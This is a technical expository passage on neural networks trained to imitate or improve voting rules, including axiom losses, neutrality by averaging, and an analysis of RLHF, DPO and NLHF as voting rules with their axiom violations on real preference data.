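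In each of the network's four layers, every node combines its own vector with messages from the nodes it is linked to, and every link updates its vector. All nodes use the same functions with the same weights. After the last layer, the network drops the voters and converts each candidate's final value into a probability of winning. The calculation never uses the names or numbers that identify voters and candidates, so swapping two voters changes nothing, and swapping two candidates swaps their probabilities.

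Borda is especially easy for this network because a candidate's node only has to add up its links. In the five-voter profile, a gets 3 × 2/3 = 2, b gets 3 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 7/3, and c gets 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so b wins.

Li and colleagues trained the network to copy five rules on elections with 3 to 50 voters and 2 to 10 candidates. One of them, the single transferable vote, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. They then tested the network on larger elections and compared it with DeepSets, which cannot handle more candidates than it was built for.

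| Accuracy (%) | Graph network, 75 voters, 15 candidates | Graph network, 100 voters, 20 candidates | DeepSets, 75 voters, 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 99 | 92 | 83 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 46 |
| Copeland | 76 | 78 | 45 |
| Maximin | 73 | 70 | 43 |
| Single transferable vote | 53 | 49 | 42 |

The graph network did better on every rule, although its elections had more candidates. Li and colleagues suggest this is because it does not have to use any capacity to approximate neutrality. The amount of training data probably matters too. Li and colleagues trained on 100,000 elections, whereas Anil and Bao used about 20 million, and their DeepSets network copied Borda with 96 percent accuracy. The comparison therefore suggests that a network with built-in neutrality needs far fewer examples, but DeepSets might still catch up if trained on more.

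The results for the single transferable vote are the reverse of the opening case. The graph network elected the wrong candidate in about half of the largest elections, yet its probabilities satisfied anonymity and neutrality in all of them. These guarantees cover only the probabilities, so the final step of choosing a winner can still violate neutrality, for example by breaking a tie in favour of the candidate with the lower number. Allowing ties avoids this.

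The graph design also has a cost that Li and colleagues overlook, because it cannot represent every neutral and anonymous rule. Consider eight voters with these ballots:

- a > b > c > d, b > c > d > a, c > d > a > b, d > a > b > c
- a > c > b > d, c > b > d > a, b > d > a > c, d > a > c > b

Here a beats b and c by five to three and loses to d by six to two. Both b and c beat d by five to three and tie with each other. Copeland therefore elects a, which has two victories, while each of the others has one. But every candidate appears in each of the four places exactly twice, so all four candidate nodes receive the same collection of scores in the first layer. The voter nodes also remain identical, because each has one link of every kind. The same happens in every later layer, so the network gives the four candidates equal probabilities whatever its weights are.

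The paper's claim that this design can approximate any voting rule is therefore wrong. Profiles as balanced as this one are rare, so they do not explain the 78 percent accuracy on Copeland. DeepSets does not have this problem because its encoder can record the order of each pair, as in the table of averages.

### Averaging over renamed elections

A designer can also make any existing network neutral by running it on every renamed version of a profile. Let s(P) be the network's scores for the candidates. For each renaming σ, we compute the scores on σ(P), give them back their original names and then take the average:

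s̄(P) = (1/m!) Σ σ⁻¹(s(σ(P)))

Renaming the candidates in P first only changes the order in which this procedure runs through the same m! versions. The averages stay the same apart from the new names, so the result is neutral. Averaging does not change a network that was already neutral. The method therefore excludes no neutral rule, and an averaged DeepSets network could still copy Copeland on the eight-voter profile.

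This method requires m! evaluations for each election with m candidates, which means 120 for five candidates, 5,040 for seven and about 3.6 million for ten. It makes the word-embedding classifier both anonymous and neutral by design. Hornischer and Terzopoulou used it for up to five candidates, and only in their third experiment, on networks trained with axiom losses and not on networks trained to copy existing rules.

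The perceptron and the convolutional network would also need averaging over the order of the voters. There are too many orders to try them all, so Hornischer and Terzopoulou sampled 12 renamings and ten voter orders for each renaming, which again makes 120 evaluations. The table shows how often each network satisfied anonymity and neutrality under impartial culture.

| Anonymity / neutrality (%) | No averaging | All renamings | Sampled renamings and voter orders |
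|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 77.8 / 75.8 | 89.2 / 100 | 89.8 / 86.8 |
| Convolutional network | 85.2 / 67.2 | 92.2 / 100 | 86.0 / 86.5 |
| Word-embedding classifier | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 100 | not needed |

Sampling loses the guarantee because a profile and its relabelled version are no longer averaged over the same set of evaluations. Their averages differ slightly, which can change the winners when a score is close to the threshold. If the program draws new samples each time, even the same profile can produce different winners on two runs.

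A program can enforce anonymity exactly, and with much less computation, by sorting the ballots, for example alphabetically, before the network receives them. Every order of the same ballots then produces the same input. Santos-Escriche and colleagues list this technique, known as canonicalisation, among the established ways to build in a symmetry.

A small experiment outside voting shows how much averaging matters when the network is in use, not only during training. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained tiny networks to classify points in a plane, where rotating a point by a certain angle leaves its class unchanged. One network averaged its outputs over all the rotations in both training and testing. Another averaged only in training and failed to reach the target accuracy of 80 percent where the first network succeeded. When Adly added averaging at test time,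 the two networks' results matched exactly because they were then performing the same calculation.

Adly also tried averaging over the wrong rotations, which was worse than not averaging at all. A designer must therefore know that the rule being copied has the symmetry before building it in. For example, if a committee's chair breaks ties, the rule is not anonymous, and a network that pools the ballots cannot copy it exactly.

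### Recovering the rule by majority vote

If the rule is neutral, we can also use the renamed versions to correct a network's errors. Suppose the network G elects the same winners as the rule F on more than half of the m! versions of a profile P. We run G on every version σ(P) and give the winners back their original names to get the answer σ⁻¹(G(σ(P))). Wherever G is right, this answer is σ⁻¹(F(σ(P))), which equals F(P) because F is neutral. More than half of the answers are therefore F(P), so a majority vote over all m! answers elects the rule's winners.

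The vote is also neutral, because renaming the candidates in P renames all the answers in the same way. If no answer has a majority, we can elect every candidate who appears in the most frequent answer, or in any of the answers tied for most frequent. This also treats all names alike.

The vote produces a perfect copy of the rule in the worst case described earlier, where a five-candidate network makes one error in each group of 120 versions. If errors cluster so that at least half of the versions in a group are wrong, the vote may elect the wrong winners in all of them. If the network errs on a share e of all profiles, such groups can contain at most a share 2e of all profiles under impartial culture. For the network in the opening case, the vote would therefore have an error rate between zero and 9.2 percent, compared with 4.6 percent before, and would never violate neutrality.

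This result does not carry over directly to Hornischer and Terzopoulou's method, because they average scores rather than taking votes. Suppose a positive score means that a candidate wins, and candidate a scores 1 in five of the six relabelled versions of a three-candidate election and −8 in the other. A vote across the versions elects a by five to one, but the average score is −0.5, so a loses under averaging. Both methods are neutral, but averaging also takes into account how confident the network is, which can help or hurt.

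### Axioms that need something else

Averaging works for anonymity and neutrality because both axioms specify exactly how the winners must change when we relabel a profile. The relabellings also form a group, meaning that any two applied in succession equal a third and each can be undone by another. The Condorcet principle has no such structure because it only relates a single profile to its winners.

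A designer can still enforce the Condorcet principle with a separate check. Li and colleagues suggest restricting the winners to the Smith set, the smallest non-empty group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that candidate. A similar filter could guarantee the Pareto principle by removing every candidate whom all voters rank below the same other candidate. Neither filter depends on the candidates' names or the order of the ballots, so a network that satisfies anonymity and neutrality would still satisfy them.

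Whether the Condorcet filter improves a copy depends on the rule being copied. Copeland's winners always belong to the Smith set, so for a copy of Copeland the filter removes only candidates that Copeland would not elect. The filter would make a perfect copy of Borda less accurate, because it forces the network to elect the Condorcet winner even when Borda fails to elect that candidate.

Independence compares different profiles, as neutrality does, but it only rules out some candidates in the second profile rather than specifying the winners. A designer could try to build it in by showing the network only two candidates at a time and excluding the loser. In the three-ballot cycle described earlier, however, majority comparisons exclude all three candidates. Arrow's theorem shows that no other design can guarantee independence if there are at least three candidates and the network must also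 satisfy anonymity and the Pareto principle. Training can at most make violations rarer, and a network that violates independence less often than Plurality, Borda or Copeland is no longer an exact copy of that rule.

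## Training on the axioms instead of a rule's winners

An experimenter can make violations of independence or any other axiom rarer by building the axiom into the loss. The loss penalises outputs that violate the axiom, so the network learns its own voting rule instead of being trained on the winners under Borda or Copeland.

In 2013 Xia proposed using axioms to evaluate learned voting rules. In 2019 Ben Armstrong and Kate Larson used data from Canadian federal elections to train networks on a single axiom, the Condorcet principle. Matone, Abramowitz and colleagues point out in *DeepVoting* (2024) that this loss depended on one profile and its outcome, so it could not be used to train networks on axioms that compare profiles. In 2022 Farhad Mohsin and colleagues trained models to balance fairness between groups of voters against measures of efficiency. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report that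 the resulting rules compete well with Plurality and Borda. In their own third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou combine several axioms.

### From an axiom to a loss

An axiom is either satisfied or violated, and a small change in one weight usually leaves the winners unchanged, so checking the axiom directly provides little gradient for backpropagation. An axiom loss changes gradually with the network's outputs and falls to zero when they satisfy the axiom.

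Let p(x) be the network's output for alternative x on profile P, between 0 and 1, and let q(x) be the same output rescaled so that all the outputs add up to 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q, q′) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/q′(x)), measures how far apart two such sets of shares are. It is zero only if they are identical. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's losses then amount to the following:

- Anonymity: (1/N) Σ KL(q, qᵣ), where qᵣ are the shares after the r-th of N random reorderings of the voters.
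- Condorcet principle: −ln q(a) if a is the Condorcet winner, and 0 if there is none. This is the divergence from a target that gives a the whole share.
- Pareto principle: Σ p(y), with one term for each pair x, y such that every voter ranks x above y.
- Independence: Σ KL((x, y), (x, y)ᵣ), which compares the outputs for a random pair x, y before and after a reshuffling of every ballot that keeps x and y in the same order. The sum covers N such pairs.
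- No winner: max(0.5 − p*, 0), where p* is the largest output.

In the five-voter profile from the opening section, a is the Condorcet winner and every voter ranks b above c. Suppose the network outputs 0.40 for a, 0.45 for b and 0.15 for c. The Condorcet loss is −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92, and it would fall to about 0.22 if the output for a rose to 0.80. The Pareto loss is 0.15, the output for c. The no-winner loss is 0.05, the gap between the largest output, 0.45, and the 0.50 threshold for winning.

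Without the no-winner loss, a network could achieve a low loss by electing nobody. If its outputs are all tiny and hardly vary from profile to profile, the anonymity, independence and Pareto losses are close to zero. The Condorcet loss does not prevent this either, since it depends only on a's share of the total output, not on how large that total is.

A network can also satisfy some axioms trivially by electing every alternative, and the no-winner loss doesn't prevent this. A rule under which all alternatives always tie is anonymous and neutral, and independence never applies to it because no alternative loses. The Condorcet and Pareto losses are needed to make a network choose among the alternatives. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried every combination of the Condorcet, Pareto and independence losses on the word-embedding classifier. In some cases independence applied to too few test profiles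 for an estimate, so those networks must have elected every alternative on almost every profile.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou call this training unsupervised because no existing rule provides labels. However, the Condorcet loss in effect uses the Condorcet winner as a label wherever one exists, which is on about 79 percent of their profiles. On those profiles, the training closely resembles imitating Copeland.

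A network can also have a small loss and still violate the axiom. Suppose reordering the voters in a two-candidate election changes the outputs from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51. The divergence is less than 0.001, but a different candidate wins.

### What the losses achieved

Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained their three designs for 15,000 steps of 200 profiles, with up to 55 voters and five alternatives. They minimised the plain sum of the chosen losses. The word-embedding classifier used the no-winner, Condorcet and Pareto losses, the combination that had worked best in their comparison. The perceptron and the convolutional network also used the anonymity and independence losses, and no design used a neutrality loss.

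The networks' neutrality violations before averaging, on roughly a quarter to a third of profiles, therefore don't show whether such a loss works. Even with the anonymity loss, the perceptron and the convolutional network violated anonymity on 22 and 15 percent of profiles, respectively. The independence loss made no visible difference. Both networks satisfied independence on 39.5 percent of profiles, compared with 41.8 percent for the classifier, which had no such loss.

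The best network was the word-embedding classifier with averaging over all renamings. Averaging raised its mean satisfaction rate over the five axioms from 81.7 to 87.6 percent, and neutrality accounts for 5.5 points of that 5.9-point gain. The loss functions mainly improved the Condorcet and Pareto rates.

### An election the network decides differently

Under impartial culture, the network's winners differ from those of each established rule in the comparison on at least 9 percent of profiles. Many of these disagreements are about ties. Black's rule is the closest match, differing from the network on 9 percent. On 7.2 percent of profiles, one of the two elects all of the other's winners and at least one more. Each elects somebody the other rejects on only 1.8 percent.

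Hornischer and Terzopoulou searched 10,000 profiles for small elections in which the network shares no winner with its five closest rules. They print this one, with eight voters:

- a > b > e > d > c
- e > b > d > a > c
- d > b > c > e > a
- a > c > b > e > d
- e > b > c > a > d
- b > a > e > c > d
- e > a > c > d > b
- a > b > d > e > c

The network elects a alone, which none of the established rules does. Under Plurality, a and e tie with three first places each. Borda elects b, with 21 points to 20 for a and 19 for e. In head-to-head contests, b beats c, d and e and ties with a, while a beats only c and d and ties with b and e. Copeland therefore elects b, as do Black's rule, Stable Voting and Weak Nanson.

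Hornischer and Terzopoulou find the network's choice intuitively plausible because three voters rank a first and two rank it second. But one voter ranks b first and five rank it second, so b is in the top two on more ballots than a.

None of the axioms used in training determines whether a or b should win. There is no Condorcet winner, because a and b tie, and voters do not unanimously prefer any alternative to another. The Condorcet and Pareto losses are therefore both zero on this profile, whatever the network outputs. The network's slightly higher output for a (0.51, against 0.49 for b) comes from how it generalises from other elections, so the axioms used in training cannot justify b's loss to its supporters.

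### Whether the new rule surpasses existing ones

Hornischer and Terzopoulou state in their abstract that networks trained on axioms "often surpass" existing rules. Judged by the average over the five axioms, the networks do surpass Plurality, Borda and Copeland. Whether they surpass the best established rules depends on the test run. The table gives the figures under impartial culture for a single run of 400 profiles and for the average of five runs.

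| | Independence, one run (%) | Independence, five runs (%) | Five-axiom average, one run (%) | Five-axiom average, five runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 41.2 | 45.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Stable Voting | 43.0 | 40.5 | 88.6 | 88.1 |
| Weak Nanson | 40.0 | 38.3 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| Black's rule | 35.2 | 36.0 | 87.1 | 87.2 |
| Borda | 37.2 | 37.7 | 86.5 | 86.3 |
| Copeland | 28.0 | 28.5 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

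In the single run, four established rules beat the network, including Stable Voting, Weak Nanson and Kemeny. In the five-run average the network comes first, though that comparison omits Kemeny. The change in order comes almost entirely from the independence estimates. If each run used 400 new profiles, the network's 0.4-point lead over Stable Voting has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the two are too close to rank.

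The results under the other sampling models are also inconclusive. Averaged over five runs, the network scored higher than the best of the five rules under the Euclidean model (88.6 versus 87.9 percent), but lower under the Mallows model (87.3 versus 87.6 percent) and the urn model (86.8 versus 87.8 percent).

Longer training lowered the network's average axiom satisfaction. Hornischer and Terzopoulou continued training a version that satisfied the Condorcet principle on 97.5 percent of profiles and independence on 46 percent. After another 20,000 steps, the Condorcet rate reached 100 percent and independence fell to 38.5 percent. Independence fell to 34.8 percent after 20,000 more steps, and to 31.8 percent after a final 20,000 in which they added the independence loss. The last drop could be noise, but the overall fall of 14 points is far too large for that.

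The network's good average therefore depended partly on stopping training early. The training objective did not include independence, and as the network improved on the Condorcet principle, it lost the advantage that had made it competitive. The final version averaged 86.3 percent, about the same as Borda.

The averages also don't show that Stable Voting is proven to satisfy the Condorcet principle on every profile, while the network violates it on about 3 percent of the profiles where it applies. The network satisfies independence more often than Stable Voting does, but without a guarantee for any particular election. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's more cautious wording, that the network is "comparable" to the best known rules, fits the evidence better than the claim in the abstract.

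### Committees with the fewest violations

Caiata and colleagues used axioms to label the training data instead of adding an axiom loss. Their networks elect committees of k members from five to seven alternatives. For each sampled profile, a program checks every possible committee (at most 35), counts how many of 13 axioms each one violates, and labels the profile with the committee that violates the fewest. A perceptron then learns to predict these labels. This is again imitation training, but the copied rule minimises axiom violations.

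The perceptron receives three tables of counts instead of the ballots: which alternative wins each head-to-head contest, how many voters prefer each alternative to each other one, and how many rank each alternative in each place. Reordering the voters leaves these counts unchanged, so the network is anonymous by design. It is not neutral by design, however, and its labels are not neutral either, because the program picks the alphabetically first committee when several tie for the fewest violations. Renaming the alternatives at random before labelling does not remove this bias towards early names, and violation rates for single-profile axioms do not measure its effect.

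The table shows violation rates for elections with seven alternatives, averaged over committee sizes. The Condorcet axiom here requires a committee to win if each of its members beats every non-member by a majority. The real elections come from PrefLib, a public collection of human rankings.

| Violation rate (%) | 13 axioms, synthetic | Condorcet, synthetic | 13 axioms, real | Condorcet, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
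| Learned network | 1.7 | 1.5 | 10.2 | 45.7 |
| Borda | 2.1 | 12.5 | 3.0 | 13.6 |
| Single transferable vote | 4.8 | 44.2 | 2.7 | 25.8 |
| Fewest possible violations | 0.9 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| Random committee | 23.7 | 84.5 | 30.3 | 84.1 |

On synthetic elections, the network had a lower average violation rate than any of the 14 existing rules. Its lead over Borda comes from the Condorcet axiom. Over the other 12 axioms, the average is about 1.3 percent for Borda and 1.7 percent for the network. Borda does better on several axioms of proportional representation. One of them, local stability, forbids a committee if a group of voters large enough to deserve a seat unanimously prefers some outsider to every committee member. The network violated it in 9.2 percent of elections and Borda in 5.6 percent.

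Caiata and colleagues also trained networks on labels based on only six of the axioms, which together imply the other seven under certain conditions. Surprisingly, these networks violated the six axioms 6.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 2.8 percent for the networks trained on all 13. Caiata and colleagues suggest that the simpler axioms provide an extra training signal. Tie-breaking could be another reason, because more committees tie when fewer axioms are counted, so alphabetical order determines more of the labels.

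The main result reversed on real elections. With seven alternatives, 11 of the 14 existing rules had lower average violation rates than the network, and with five alternatives, ten did. The network also lost its advantage on the Condorcet axiom, which it violated more than three times as often as Borda. In the conference version of the paper, published in 2026, Caiata and colleagues say that the network "generalizes well", but they compare its violation rate of 10.2 percent only with the 30.3 percent for random committees. The extended version also compares it with the existing rules.

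The gap is large, although the exact rates are uncertain because there are only about 20 real profiles for each number of alternatives. The change in the kind of election probably explains the gap. For the synthetic tests, Caiata and colleagues trained separate networks for each sampling model and committee size, and tested them on the same sampling model. For the real elections, they used networks trained on a mixture of synthetic models. Borda needs no training data, and its average rate rose only from 2.1 to 3.0 percent.

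They also searched for better scoring rules. Starting from Borda, a program repeatedly made small changes to the points for each place and tended to keep those that reduced violations. For a single winner among seven alternatives, it arrived at 1, 0.69, 0.51, 0.30, 0.08, 0.05 and 0 points, which lowered the violation rate from 1.0 to 0.8 percent. The gain is small, but anyone can read the resulting rule and apply it by hand, and it treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike except when breaking ties. *Optimizing Voting Rules for Social Welfare and Beyond*, by Armstrong, Kabra and Mattei, presents a website and software package that find the best scoring rule for whatever target the user selects.

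### Adjusting a copied rule

Matone and colleagues start from a copy of an existing rule and use an axiom loss to correct its violations of the participation axiom. A rule violates participation if some voter would get a better result by not voting, which voting theorists call the no-show paradox. Their networks output a lottery, which gives each candidate a probability of winning.

To compare lotteries, Matone and colleagues add up probabilities from the top of the voter's ranking. Suppose a voter ranks a > b > c, and the three candidates' probabilities of winning are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 if she votes, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 if she abstains. Abstaining raises the probability that her first choice wins from 0.2 to 0.3, and the probability that one of her top two wins from 0.7 to 0.8. Her largest gain from abstaining is therefore 0.1, and the participation loss is the largest such gain across all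 voters.

The networks first learned to copy eight rules on elections with 11 candidates and 44 voters, from the same kinds of tables that Caiata and colleagues use. The size of the tables does not depend on the number of voters, so a program can remove one ballot and run the network again. It did so for each of the 44 voters in 1,056 training profiles, and further training then reduced the sum of the participation loss and the network's departure from the copied rule. This took about 12 hours per rule. The results on 1,056 other profiles include the following:

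| Copied rule | Departure from the rule, before | Departure from the rule, after | Participation loss, before | Participation loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.0005 | 0.0294 | 0.0713 | 0.0000 |
| Copeland | 0.0000 | 0.0051 | 0.2220 | 0.0000 |
| Instant runoff | 0.1629 | 0.1629 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

The Plurality row shows another accurate copy breaking a principle. Plurality satisfies participation, because an extra first-place vote can only help the voter's favourite. The copy picked the right winner in 99.7 percent of elections with a unique winner, yet it had a clear participation loss. The repair removed this loss but moved the network much further from Plurality.

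A network can satisfy participation by ignoring the ballots, because nobody gains by abstaining if votes make no difference. The network trained to copy instant runoff, the single transferable vote for one winner, is an example. It was right in about 11 percent of elections, hardly better than picking one of 11 candidates at random, and its departure of 0.163 is also about what a network would get by ignoring the ballots.

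The Copeland result is the most promising, since the loss disappeared while the network stayed close to the rule. But Matone and colleagues cite a theorem that participation and the Condorcet principle are incompatible when there are at least four candidates and 12 voters. The adjusted network must therefore fail to elect some Condorcet winners or still violate participation on profiles outside the test.

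The zeros are also open to doubt. The printed formula for the participation loss reverses the two lotteries, so it would penalise a network when voting helps the voter. This may be only a slip in the text, but the network that copied Borda also had a participation loss of 0.0000 before any adjustment, although its accuracy was only 84 percent. Removing a ballot slightly changes most of a network's outputs, so there should be at least a few small violations among so many voters. The work was still a preprint when Caiata and colleagues cited it in their 2026 conference paper, and its results need an independent check.

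### How much each axiom should count

Because of Arrow's theorem, training on axioms always involves a trade-off. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's five-axiom average gives each axiom equal weight, which is a value judgement. The established rules in their comparison differ only on independence, which none of them can fully satisfy, and on the Condorcet principle, which Saari and others reject, so these two axioms alone determine how the rules rank.

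Small changes in the weights given to the axioms can change which method ranks higher. In the five-run figures under impartial culture, the network scores 5.4 points higher than Stable Voting on independence and 3.2 points lower on the Condorcet principle, so Stable Voting ranks higher once the Condorcet principle has about 1.7 times the weight of independence.

Equal weights also give a good score to a dictatorship. A rule that always elects the first voter's favourite satisfies neutrality, the Pareto principle and independence on every profile. By a rough calculation for elections of the same sizes under impartial culture, it would satisfy anonymity on 22 percent of profiles and the Condorcet principle on somewhat more than half of the profiles where that principle applies. Its average would be about 76 percent, close to the 77 percent for the perceptron and the convolutional network without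 averaging. Most people would not accept a dictator in exchange for perfect independence, so the average does not reflect how they value the axioms.

One reply is that every method of choosing a voting rule involves such judgements, and explicit weights at least let people dispute them. Someone who chooses Borda over Copeland also gives up the Condorcet principle for other advantages, but without stating how much each is worth. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists two questions as unsolved: who should choose the axioms and loss weights, and how to make those choices "transparent and contestable".

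The reply works better for weights in an evaluation than for weights in a training loss. Anyone can recalculate an average with different weights, but the effect of a loss weight is hard to predict. For example, adding the independence loss late in training did not raise independence. The formulas also contain weights that are easy to overlook. The anonymity loss is an average over the sampled reorderings, while the independence loss is a sum over the sampled pairs. Doubling the number of samples therefore doubles the weight of independence but not that of anonymity.

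A designer can reduce the problem by weighing fewer axioms against each other. Anonymity and neutrality can be built into the network's design, and a filter can enforce the Condorcet principle, which leaves independence as the main thing to improve by training. Someone who agrees with Saari can then ask the designer to remove the filter, without working out what a different weight in the loss would do.

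## Axiom violations in the methods that train language models on human preferences

Developers of language models also combine many people's rankings into one, usually without choosing a voting rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score, is trained to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. People often disagree about which answer is better, but each answer gets only one score, so their conflicting choices have to be combined. The answers are like candidates in an election, and the people comparing them are like voters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes loss functions as implicit aggregation rules.

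### How fitted scores reproduce Borda

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability e^u(a)/(e^u(a) + e^u(b)), where u(a) and u(b) are the answers' scores. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that any answer can receive any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores to make the solution unique.

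Without the penalty, the best-fitting scores make the expected number of comparisons won by each answer equal the number it actually won. Expected wins rise with an answer's score, so an answer with more wins has a higher score. If every voter compares every pair, an answer's number of wins equals its Borda points.

In the five-voter profile from the opening section, three voters rank a > b > c and two rank b > c > a. The best-fitting scores are 0 for a, 0.31 for b and −1.24 for c, so b comes first although a majority of voters rank a first. The fitted model puts a's chance of beating b at 42 percent and of beating c at 78 percent, while the true share is 60 percent in both cases. The two errors cancel in a's total. More comparisons from the same mix of voters would not change the scores.

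These methods also have Borda's other weaknesses. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people may gain by misreporting their preferences. In this example, the three voters who prefer a could make it win by ranking b last.

### Two training methods as voting rules

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, examine two alternatives to this procedure. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, making the answers people prefer more probable relative to their original probabilities. Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) sets up a game between two copies of the model. Each copy proposes an answer and is scored by the share of people who prefer its answer to the other's, minus a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities.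 The trained model is the equilibrium of this game.

Both methods take a profile and a reference, which is the original model's probability for each answer, and produce new probabilities. The exact optimum of DPO multiplies each reference probability by s(x)^(1/β) and rescales the products to add up to 1, where s(x) = e^(u(x)) is the answer's Bradley–Terry strength and β controls how strongly the reference restrains training. At the usual value of β = 0.1, DPO raises the strengths to the tenth power. If the three answers in the five-voter profile start out equally probable, answer b gets about 95 percent and answer a gets less than 5 percent. NLHF has a similar parameter, τ, which multiplies its penalty. With τ = 0.01, NLHF gives answer a more than 99.9 percent, because a wins both of its head-to-head contests.

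Holliday and colleagues test the two methods against these axioms:

- Monotonicity: if a voter moves an answer up and changes nothing else, its probability does not fall.
- Positive involvement: if a new voter joins who ranks an answer first, its probability does not fall.
- Negative involvement: if a new voter joins who ranks an answer last, its probability does not rise.
- Commutativity: training on one group of voters and then on another gives the same result as the reverse order, where the output of the first round is the reference for the second.

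The first three come from voting theory, and commutativity comes from the theory of how to revise beliefs in the light of evidence. For comparison, Holliday and colleagues use a version of proportional Borda, which multiplies each reference probability by e^(ηB(x)), where B(x) is the answer's Borda score and η is a fixed positive number. They provide computer-checked proofs of all the results in this table:

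| Rule | Monotonicity | Positive and negative involvement | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional Borda | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| DPO | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| NLHF | Satisfied only if τ ≥ 3/8 | Violated | Violated |

The bound of 3/8 applies to voters who compare only some of the answers. If every voter ranks all of them, NLHF satisfies monotonicity exactly when τ is at least 1/8. The values used in practice can be far lower. Rémi Munos and colleagues, who introduced NLHF, tried values from 0.005 to 0.02.

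NLHF can make an answer less probable when the answer gains support. Suppose three answers form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If a voter moves x above y, y becomes less probable. Because z loses to y, this makes z more probable, which hurts x because z beats x. The harm to x can outweigh its gain against y. A large τ prevents this by keeping all the probabilities close to the reference.

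NLHF violates commutativity because the effect of a profile depends on which answers are currently probable. Under DPO, each profile multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends only on the votes, so the order of the profiles does not matter.

### Why DPO is not simply Borda

DPO's failure on involvement is surprising, because researchers often describe it as a form of Borda. Proportional Borda satisfies both involvement axioms because a new voter who ranks x first among m answers gives it m − 1 points and every other answer at most m − 2, so x gains on all the others.

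Bradley–Terry strengths do not behave this way. In an example from the proof by Holliday and colleagues, three voters rank a > c > b, c > a > b and c > b > a, which gives a, b and c strengths in the proportion 3.14 : 1 : 9.88. When a fourth voter joins with a > b > c, the proportion becomes 3 : 1 : 3. Although the new voter ranks a first and a's Borda lead over b grows from two points to three, a's strength relative to b falls from 3.14 to 3.

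This happens because an answer's strength depends on the strength of its opponents. c looked very strong, so beating it added to a's strength. The new ballot makes c look much weaker, so a's win over c counts for less. The ballot also gives b its first win over c.

DPO raises this seemingly small drop to the tenth power, so the factor by which it favours a over b falls from about 94,000 to about 59,000. If the original model makes b 59,000 times as probable as a, and c practically impossible, then a's probability after DPO training falls from 61 to 50 percent.

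This is consistent with the equivalence with Borda, which concerns only the order of the answers. For DPO, the equivalence holds if voters submit complete rankings and the reference gives every answer the same probability. The strengths in the example follow the Borda order, with c ahead of a and b at first, and a and c tied after the fourth voter joins. But DPO's probabilities depend on the ratios between strengths and on the reference.

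### Violations on real preference data

Holliday and colleagues looked for violations in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 profiles. Each profile has four answers to a prompt and an average of about 17 voters. The researchers calculated the exact DPO and NLHF results with references from three base models: Mistral Nemo, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.

These references are often extremely lopsided, because small differences in the probability of each word multiply over a long answer. In one profile, Mistral Nemo assigns a single answer a probability of about 0.9999997. As a result, in most profiles no single voter can shift an answer's probability by even one percentage point, which also makes violations rare. Holliday and colleagues call this kind of rarity "hardly reassuring", so they count only the profiles in which changing or removing one voter's ranking can move the relevant answer's probability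 by at least one percentage point. Between 13 and 332 profiles qualify, depending on the axiom, model and settings. The table shows how many of these contain a violation of at least one percentage point, with τ = 0.01 for NLHF and β = 0.1 for DPO.

| Method and axiom | Mistral Nemo | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, monotonicity | 14 of 211 (6.6%) | 8 of 171 (4.7%) | 6 of 172 (3.5%) |
| NLHF, involvement | 15 of 148 (10.1%) | 6 of 110 (5.5%) | 5 of 123 (4.1%) |
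| DPO, involvement | 22 of 158 (13.9%) | 16 of 105 (15.2%) | 21 of 107 (19.6%) |

These counts are between 0.4 and 1.7 percent of all the profiles that each method can handle. These lower figures are a better guide to how often a violation would occur in data like CoVal, while the higher ones are a better guide to how the methods treat voters who can change the outcome. A profile counts if any one of its voters produces a violation, so even the higher figures are not the chance that a given voter's ranking backfires.

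The median violation is mostly between 5 and 10 percentage points, but some violations are far larger. In one profile, adding a voter who ranks an answer first cuts its probability under DPO from 87 to 27 percent. In another, adding a voter who ranks an answer last raises its probability from 7 to more than 99 percent.

The largest DPO violations depend on lopsided references. When Holliday and colleagues gave all four answers the same probability in the reference, they found only negligible involvement violations for DPO, while NLHF still produced violations of about 20 points. Every type of violation remained when they only made the references less concentrated and kept the answers in the same order. Stronger regularisation helps NLHF. At τ = 0.05 and above, they found no monotonicity violations of a percentage point or more.

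Commutativity violations are much more common. With τ = 0.01, between 18 and 21 percent of all profiles can be split into two groups of voters so that the order of training changes the result by at least one point. In the median case, at least 35 percent of the probability ends up on different answers. In one profile, training on the first group and then the second gives nearly all the probability to one answer, and the reverse order gives nearly all of it to another. These are the worst splits the researchers found, so an arbitrary split would usually matter less. But they tried only some of the possible splits and left out the most varied profiles, so the true share of affected profiles may be higher. Developers often train language models in several stages, and with NLHF the order of the stages could change the outcome.

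### A flawed objective and a flawed approximation

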